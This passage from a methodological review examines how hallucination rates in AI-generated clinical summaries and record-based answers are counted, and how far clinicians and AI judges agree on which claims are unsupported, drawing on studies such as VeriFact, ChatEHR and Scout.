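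Counting claims has a problem too, because the number of claims depends on the splitter. In the summary that produced the odd claim about an echocardiogram and orbital cellulitis, a splitter that paired all four tests with all three conditions would get 12 claims from one phrase. If the judge accepted all 12, the summary's error rate would fall even though its text was the same.

### Long answers and averages

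A model can lower its hallucination rate per claim by writing more. If one claim in a ten-claim answer is unsupported, the rate is 10%. Adding ten correct details that nobody asked for lowers the rate to 5%, but the error is still there and the reader has more text to search.

Padding of this kind is common in answers from patient records. Cahoon and colleagues compared the facts in models' answers with those in BRIE's reference answers. Depending on the model and how it searched the record, between 37% and 83% of the facts in its answers were not in the reference. Nearly all of the additional facts the researchers checked were in the patient's record, so they would count as supported and lower the share of facts counted as errors.

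Counting affected answers has the opposite bias, because a longer answer has more claims that could be unsupported. If 1% of claims are unsupported and the errors fall at random, about 10% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one, compared with 39% of fifty-claim answers. A study that reports only one of these rates should at least give the average length of the answers.

Length matters again when researchers combine answers. They can work out a rate for each answer and average the rates, or they can pool all the claims and calculate a single rate. If answer *i* has *n<sub>i</sub>* claims, of which *u<sub>i</sub>* are unsupported, and there are *N* answers, then

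$$\text{averaged rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{u_i}{n_i}, \qquad \text{pooled rate} = \frac{\sum_i u_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

The averaged and pooled rates are equal when every answer has the same number of claims, as in the ten-answer example. They can differ widely when the number of claims varies. For example, if one answer has two claims and another has 38, and each has one unsupported claim, the averaged rate is 26% and the pooled rate is 5%.

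Averaging the rates of individual answers gives every answer equal weight, which suits a reader who sees one answer at a time. But it makes the result sensitive to very short answers, where one unsupported claim can produce a rate of 50% or 100%. Su and colleagues averaged this way, so their 2.35% may differ from the share of all claims that were unsupported.

### Errors per summary at Stanford

ChatEHR's monitoring produces a count instead of a percentage. Shah and colleagues checked 719 summaries after the launch and found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary, or 2.33 unsupported claims in total. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged about four. The overall average therefore describes neither half well.

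During the pilot, 447 summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims each, and 44% had at most one. The later figures look better, but that may be because the summaries were shorter or users asked for different things. About 150 people used the pilot, and more than 1,000 used the tool after the launch.

Converting these counts into percentages requires knowing the summaries' lengths. If a typical summary had 28 claims, like the AI-written ones in VeriFact's dataset, 2.33 errors would be about 8% of them, compared with about 2% if it had 100 claims. Even with the number of sentences, a reader could not calculate the share that contained an error, because one sentence can contain several errors.

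A rate per sentence can sometimes be converted to a rate per note. Asgari and colleagues' rate of 1.47% of sentences works out to 0.42 hallucinations per note. This figure has the same form as ChatEHR's 0.73, but comparing the two still isn't fair because Asgari and colleagues checked notes against the transcript of one consultation, while ChatEHR's judge searches a patient's record.

The count of 2.33 is also less precise than it looks, because ChatEHR's check works on overlapping chunks of text instead of atomic claims. Two mistakes that the judge describes together could count as one, and a mistake in the overlap between two chunks could count twice.

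These figures cover summaries, not direct answers to questions, and the boundary between them depends partly on wording. Shah and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify each request. They count "Summarize this patient's medical history" as summarization but "What is this patient's medical history?" as question answering. The two requests could produce much the same text, but only the summary would be checked. A worked example in the classifier's instructions also gives a request for a discharge summary the number for text classification, apparently by mistake, so some summaries may have gone unchecked too.

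Question answering was the most common type of request, at 42.3%. Its ratings were 77.3% positive, compared with 67.3% for summaries, but only about 5% of users left any feedback. Users could also give a thumbs-up without comparing the answer with the chart.

### Rates from newer models

Two studies from autumn 2026 report hallucination rates for questions about patient records. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, gave models 200 questions from EHRNoteQA with the patient's discharge notes and a list of possible answers. They checked the explanation each model gave for its choice. Cahoon and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Kimi K2.6, on BRIE and checked answers to a sample of 50 questions for facts with no basis in the record.

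| Study | Model | Unit | What counts as an error | AI judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Claims, averaged over explanations | Contradicts the notes or another claim in the explanation | Gemma 4 31B | 2.8% |
| Jang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024 | Same | Same | Same | 14.2% |
| Cahoon and colleagues | Nine models combined | Facts in the answers | The check finds no supporting passage in the record | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.8% |

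The comparison between GPT-5.4-mini and Llama is fair because only the model differed. The last row does not show that BRIE's nine models hallucinate less than GPT-5.4-mini, because the studies count different errors. If a model invented an allergy, Cahoon and colleagues would count it, but Jang and colleagues would not. If it repeated an old prescription that a later note cancels, Jang and colleagues should count it as a contradiction, but it could pass the BRIE check, which needs only one supporting passage.

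Jang and colleagues also count every claim involved in a contradiction, so one conflict between two statements can add two errors. On medical exam questions, they used a broader definition that includes claims no reference could confirm or refute. GPT-5.4-mini's rate on those questions was 15.3%, more than five times its rate on patient records. Both the task and the definition changed, so the difference cannot be attributed to either alone. They also ran the models with reasoning modes off, which may have made some of them less accurate than in normal use.

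BRIE's 0.8% has an unclear denominator. BRIE describes the figure in its results section as a share of the facts in the models' answers, but according to its methods section, it checked only facts missing from the reference answer. These made up 57% of the facts in Claude Opus 4.7's answers when it read the most recent notes. If 0.8% of them were unsupported and all the facts that did appear in the reference answer were correct, the rate for the whole answer would be about 0.5%.

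Both figures are low, but either could still mean a fair number of flawed answers. If each answer had 20 facts and 0.8% of all facts were unsupported, distributed at random, about one answer in seven would contain an unsupported fact.

The omission rate is the share of facts in the reference answer that a model's answer leaves out. It was 22% for the best combination in the study, Claude Opus 4.7 reading the most recent notes. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.8% rate of unsupported facts, because the reference answers were much shorter than many of the models' answers. Counting errors per answer allows a rough comparison. The reference answers had a median of five supporting facts, so a typical answer left out about one. If that answer contained 20 facts, about 0.16 of them would be unsupported on average. Omissions would still be several times as common as unsupported facts, but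 the gap would be much smaller than the one between the percentages.

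## Whether clinicians and AI judges agree on what is unsupported

A person or a language model decided which claims were unsupported for every rate in the previous section. Researchers usually justify using an AI judge by showing that it agrees with clinicians. But clinicians also disagree with one another, mostly over the claims that matter here, the ones that at least one of them would reject.

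### How often clinicians agree

Three clinicians labelled every statement in the VeriFact dataset, spending about two and a half minutes on each label. Chung and colleagues measured *percent agreement*, the share of clinician pairs who gave the same statement the same label. With three pairs per statement, a statement scores 100% if all three clinicians chose the same label, 33% if they split two to one, and 0% if each chose a different label.

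Percent agreement can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the others. Chung and colleagues therefore also calculated Gwet's AC1, which adjusts for this:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

Here *p<sub>a</sub>* is the observed agreement, *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *π<sub>k</sub>* is the share of all labels that are *k*. AC1 is read the same way as kappa, but the agreement expected by chance is calculated differently.

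Suppose two clinicians check the same 100 claims. Each rejects five, with no overlap, so they agree on 90. Kappa is −0.05, because two people who each approve 95% of claims would agree 90.5% of the time by chance. AC1 is 0.89, because it estimates chance agreement at only 9.5%. Kappa seems too low for two people who agree on 90 claims out of 100, but AC1 does not show that they never agreed on a single unsupported claim.

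The table shows the clinicians' agreement on atomic claims, with AC1 in brackets.

| Claims included | AI-written text | Clinician-written text |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.5% (0.88) | 73.3% (0.64) |
| At least one clinician chose Supported | 88.7% (0.88) | 75.5% (0.71) |
| At least one chose Not Supported | 34.0% (0.09) | 33.2% (0.02) |
| At least one chose Not Addressed | 31.1% (0.03) | 45.7% (0.25) |

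Much of the drop to 34.0% agreement comes from how that row selects claims. A claim is included if at least one of the three clinicians calls it Not Supported. If the other two think it is supported, agreement on that claim is 33%. So 34.0% is roughly what we would expect if nearly every claim in the row had a two-to-one split.

Even careful clinicians could produce this figure. If every claim in a text were supported and three clinicians each wrongly rejected 3% of the claims at random, about 9% of the claims would have at least one rejection, and the clinicians' agreement on those claims would be 33.4%.

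The three clinicians rarely all rejected the same statement. Across both kinds of text and both units, at least one clinician chose Not Supported for 3,402 statements. Average agreement was between 31% and 34% for each type of statement, which implies that only about 4% to 8% of the 3,402 were unanimous. Most of the others were two-to-one splits, and on 478 all three clinicians chose different labels. In the AI-written text, where most labels were Supported, the clinician who disagreed with the other two was probably often the one who rejected the claim.

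When only one clinician marks a claim as unsupported, she may have noticed a conflict that her colleagues missed. She may also have missed the line that supports the claim, or applied a stricter standard, like the raters who labelled sound inferences about heart attack patients as hallucinations. The agreement figures don't show which explanation is right. Whatever the reason, two clinicians working alone would produce rather different lists of unsupported claims from the same text.

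Clinicians agreed more often on the "Not Addressed" label in the clinician-written text, where several people could search the MIMIC-III notes for the same missing fact and all find nothing.

### Whether VeriFact beats the average clinician

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks text against a record better than the average clinician does, because its best agreement with the final human labels was 92.7%, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

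VeriFact's 92.7% and the clinicians' 88.5% are not directly comparable, because the first is for whole sentences and the second is for atomic claims. On sentences from the same AI-written summaries, clinicians agreed with each other 84.7% of the time, which makes VeriFact's lead larger. On atomic claims, however, VeriFact's best result was 88.8%, almost the same as the clinicians'.

The larger problem is that Chung and colleagues compared VeriFact with the clinicians' majority label, but compared the clinicians with one another. More clinicians had already settled the three-way disagreements in the majority label. Two clinicians can disagree because either one made a mistake, whereas a majority vote removes most individual mistakes. Someone who is right 95% of the time will therefore usually agree more with a majority than with another person who is right 95% of the time.

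The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the average clinician matched the final label. In a two-to-one split, two of the three clinicians match it. When all three differ, one matches it, because there are only three possible labels. The middle column below gives a range because the estimate depends on how many three-way disagreements each row contains.

| Statements | Clinicians with one another | Average clinician with final label (calculated) | Best VeriFact result with final label |
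|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, atomic claims | 88.5% | 92% to 94% | 88.8% |
| AI-written, sentences | 84.7% | 90% to 92% | 92.7% |
| Clinician-written, atomic claims | 73.3% | 82% to 87% | 64.9% |
| Clinician-written, sentences | 66.6% | 78% to 83% | 66.8% |

On this estimate, VeriFact does about as well as the average clinician on AI-written sentences and worse on everything else. But the calculation overstates the clinicians' performance, because each clinician's own vote helped decide the final label. It would be fairer to compare VeriFact with individual clinicians, as the clinicians were compared with each other. Other researchers can do this because the dataset that Chung and colleagues released includes every clinician's labels as well as VeriFact's.

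As in Med-HEAL, the AI judge also has to beat one that approves everything, which is hard here because most claims in the AI-written summaries were supported. Chung and colleagues show the mix of labels in a chart, but their agreement figures also set limits on it. With agreement of 88.5% and an AC1 of 0.88, *p<sub>e</sub>* can be at most about 0.08, which means that at least 91% of the individual clinicians' labels on these claims were Supported. (It can't have been more than about 94%, or the clinicians would have disagreed less often than they did.)

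A judge that always answered "Supported" would match an individual clinician's label at least 91% of the time, more often than the clinicians matched one another. It would match the final label on at least 86% of claims, and the real figure could easily be higher than VeriFact's 88.8%. With only five retrieved facts per claim, VeriFact matched the final label 70.9% of the time, clearly less often than always answering "Supported" would.

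When errors are rare, a judge that approves every claim will agree with clinicians on most of them but never find an error, so overall agreement is a poor basis for choosing a judge. The share of unsupported claims the judge catches and the share of its flagged claims that are unsupported are more informative.

### Checking the judge at Duke

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, answers both questions for a small sample. Scout is Duke's record search tool. In the trial, which was the main part of the study, 20 clinical staff from seven specialties each completed a realistic task for ten patients, using Scout for five and only the ordinary record system for the other five. Cases took an average of 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without. Senior physicians, who did not know which cases had involved Scout, scored both sets of work similarly for accuracy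 (8.3 out of 10 with Scout and 8.1 without).

Those scores don't measure how accurate Scout is by itself, because the participants had been told to verify its output. Gao and colleagues therefore also checked 70 of Scout's outputs with an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using prompts that match the ones Stanford uses for ChatEHR. The judge compared each piece of text with the passages Scout had cited. If it found anything unsupported, it repeated the comparison using the full text of the relevant documents.

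The judge flagged 51 claims, 27 as hallucinations and 24 as inaccuracies. It found nothing wrong with 47 of the 70 outputs.

The researchers then checked every claim in five of the outputs by hand:

| | Record supports the claim | Record does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the claim | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Judge passed the claim | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| **Total** | **181** | **6** | **187** |

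Eleven of the 17 flags were wrong. In several cases, the judge missed evidence in the chart that Scout had cited correctly. In others, it flagged wording that summarised the record accurately, or flagged Scout for leaving out something the task didn't require.

One of the judge's explanations contradicts itself. It includes chronic gum disease and tooth loss among the conditions the judge could not verify, but then cites the patient's problem lists as confirming both. It also includes the objection that the record confirms the patient's sleep apnoea but not current use of a breathing machine. This objection may be fair, but it is hard to find among the mistaken ones.

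Two of the six correct flags were on claims that were true but for which Scout hadn't cited the right source. The others involved outdated information that a newer note contradicted, or symptoms that Scout had put in the wrong category. The reviewers found related content in the chart for all 17 claims, although the judge had labelled nine of them as hallucinations, or made-up information.

The same five outputs therefore have three error rates:

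- **9.1%** (17 of 187) if we accept all of the judge's flags.
- **3.2%** (6 of 187) if we count the flags that the reviewers upheld.
- **2.1%** (4 of 187) if we leave out the two true claims with missing citations.

The appropriate figure is 3.2% if a grounded answer must cite its evidence, or 2.1% if the record only has to support the claim. The judge's own figure is about three or four times too high under either definition.

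The judge correctly passed 170 of the 181 supported claims, a *specificity* of 93.9%. Of the 17 claims it flagged, 6 were unsupported, a precision of 35%. It caught all six unsupported claims, but six is too few to show that it rarely misses one. A judge that catches only 70% of unsupported claims would catch all six about 12% of the time.

The precision is also uncertain, because with only 17 flags the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 62%. The five outputs may also have been unusual, since they contained 17 of the 51 flags, an average of 3.4 each, compared with about 0.5 for the other 65. If those 65 outputs were about as long as the five, the judge flagged only about 1.4% of their claims, so its specificity on them must have been at least 98.6%. The 93.9% may therefore understate the judge's usual specificity. The reviewers also belonged to the team that built Scout,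 so an outside check would be more convincing.

Shah and colleagues used the same prompts at Stanford and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Reducing that figure by two thirds would be a mistake, because Stanford used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and a different method of retrieving evidence, so its share of false flags could be much higher or lower. But the Duke results are a good reason to check a sample by hand before treating such a count as the number of errors.

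### Why a good judge can raise mostly false flags

About two thirds of an AI judge's flags were wrong despite its 93.9% specificity, because the five outputs contained 181 supported claims and only six unsupported ones. The judge correctly flagged all six unsupported claims, but it also wrongly flagged 11 supported ones, or about 6% of the 181.

If *r* is the share of claims that are unsupported, *s* is the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags, then

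$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

The table applies this formula to a judge that catches every unsupported claim.

| Claims that are unsupported | Precision at 93.9% specificity | Precision at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 50% |
| 3.2% | 35% | 77% |
| 10% | 65% | 92% |
| 30% | 88% | 98% |

A judge that looks excellent on a weak model that gets 30% of its claims wrong would look poor on a strong model that gets 1% wrong. A hospital that switches to a better model should expect a larger share of the same judge's flags to be false. Tests on older models with many errors can make a judge look more precise than it will be in use.

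False flags also make models look more alike. Suppose one model gets 1% of its claims wrong and another gets 3% wrong. With 93.9% specificity, the judge would flag 7.0% of the first model's claims and 8.9% of the second's. It would still rank the models correctly, but the second model's error rate would look only about a quarter higher than the first's, rather than three times as high. A model with no errors would still appear to have an error rate of 6.1%.

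If researchers know *s* and *f* from a hand-checked sample, they can estimate the true rate from the share of claims that the judge flagged:

$$r = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

This works only if *s* and *f* are the same in the sample as in the rest of the data. In the Duke study, *f* was 6.1% in the five outputs but probably below 2% in the others. Applying the 6.1% to all 70 outputs could give an error rate below zero.

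The judge is still useful for screening. At Duke, a reviewer who trusted the claims it passed could have checked 17 claims instead of 187 and found all six problems. Eleven of those checks would have been unnecessary, but that is little work compared with the 170 checks avoided. Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and use their judge as a screening tool, alongside expert review and a growing set of cases that people have already checked.

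### Whether automatic scores rank systems as people do

Choosing between models requires less than measuring their exact error rates, because it is enough to put them in the right order. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, tested whether automatic scores can do this. They took answers from 28 systems to 100 ArchEHR-QA cases, 2,800 answers in total. Three medical students from a pool of 26 rated each answer on three questions:

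- Does it answer the question fully, partially or not at all?
- Does it use the evidence in the note, or does the note refute any of it?
- Does it add general medical knowledge, and if so, is any of that knowledge wrong?

The three students often disagreed. They all gave the same rating 40% of the time on whether the answer addressed the question (kappa 0.35), 66% of the time on its use of evidence (kappa 0.22) and 45% of the time on its use of general knowledge (kappa 0.16).

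Because of these disagreements, the rate of answers containing something the note refuted varied almost fourfold depending on how Soni and Demner-Fushman combined the same ratings. In 7.3% of individual ratings, a student judged that the note refuted something in the answer. At least two of the three students agreed on this for 3.6% of answers. The researchers also used MACE, a statistical model that estimates how reliable each rater is and infers the most likely correct label. With this method, the rate was 14.0% of answers.

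The system rankings were much more stable. Ranking the systems on whether they answered the question gave almost the same order with one rating per answer as with three. Mistakes by individual raters tend to cancel out over 100 answers per system, as long as the raters don't favour particular systems.

To compare the human rankings with automatic ones, Soni and Demner-Fushman used Kendall's tau. If *C* is the number of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

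$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. The table shows some of the results, and each range covers two ways of combining the students' ratings (adding them up or using MACE).

| What the students rated | Automatic score | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | BERTScore, against the clinician's answer | 0.52 to 0.56 | 76% to 78% |
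| Answers the question | SARI, against the note's essential sentences and the question | −0.43 to −0.40 | About 29% |
| Uses the evidence | SARI, against the note's essential sentences and the question | 0.55 to 0.66 | 78% to 83% |
| Uses the evidence | F1 of the citations | 0.33 to 0.39 | 67% to 70% |
| Uses general knowledge | BERTScore, against the clinician's answer | 0.48 to 0.55 | 74% to 78% |

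Soni and Demner-Fushman conclude that automatic rankings closely matched human ones when the clinicians' answers were the reference. That description is generous, because even the best score for whether a system answers the question put more than a fifth of the pairs of systems in the wrong order. That score should be good enough to separate a strong system from a weak one, but not two that perform similarly.

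The choice of reference matters a lot, because systems whose answers resembled the note did well on using evidence but tended to do badly on answering the question. When answers failed to address the question, the students' main complaint was that they only rephrased the note. A team that scored systems only by similarity to the note could therefore choose the less helpful ones.

Citation F1, which ArchEHR-QA calls Factuality, was only moderately related to how well the students thought systems used the evidence. Soni and Demner-Fushman suggest this is because most systems chose their citations in a separate step, so the score mainly measures that step rather than how the answer uses the evidence. The X-ray that supposedly showed low oxygen levels is an example of how far the citation score and the use of evidence can differ.

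These rankings are weaker evidence about unsupported claims than they appear to be. An answer got full marks for using evidence if the note supported at least one of its statements and refuted none, so it could get full marks even if it included an invented allergy that the note didn't mention. The scale for general knowledge gave one point for adding appropriate knowledge and none for leaving it out, so it rewarded statements that count as unsupported under the strict view.

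One of the highest-rated answers shows the effect. It said that the 88-year-old woman received antibiotics for pneumonia, and added that untreated pneumonia could have led to complications. It cited sentence 5 of the note for this, but that sentence only describes her low oxygen and the X-ray. Soni and Demner-Fushman present the answer as the best on all three questions. ChatEHR's judge would probably flag it, and a comparison with these students' ratings would count the flag as the judge's error.

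### Newer work on AI judges

Soni and Demner-Fushman did not test AI judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of how researchers use these judges, has since found a sharp increase in studies in 2025 and early 2026. Most of these studies evaluate conversations with patients, but some evaluate summaries of patient records.

*Artificial Authority*, another review, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3-mini scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with clinicians' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician.

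This is strong evidence that an AI judge can score a summary roughly as a physician would, but weaker evidence that it can find the unsupported claims. Two graders can both give a summary four out of five for accuracy while objecting to different sentences. In Med-HEAL, GPT-4o and the human reviewer both rejected an answer about a fractured hip, but for different reasons.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examines this kind of disagreement in judgements of whether chatbots' answers to patients are complete. It cites an earlier study in which five open models agreed with human raters between 68% and 99% of the time, depending on what they were rating. Those are raw percentages, so they have the same problem as VeriFact's. The paper also cites evidence that AI judges tend to favour their own writing. This may affect VeriFact, because the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them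 into claims and judged them.

An AI judge's task is easier when clinicians decide in advance what it should look for. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts that a discharge summary should contain, and several language models voted on whether each fact was there. The models' majority vote agreed almost perfectly with that of seven physicians. Looking for a known fact is much easier than searching a whole record for evidence against a claim, so the high agreement is unsurprising. The method is well suited to finding omissions but not to finding invented additions.
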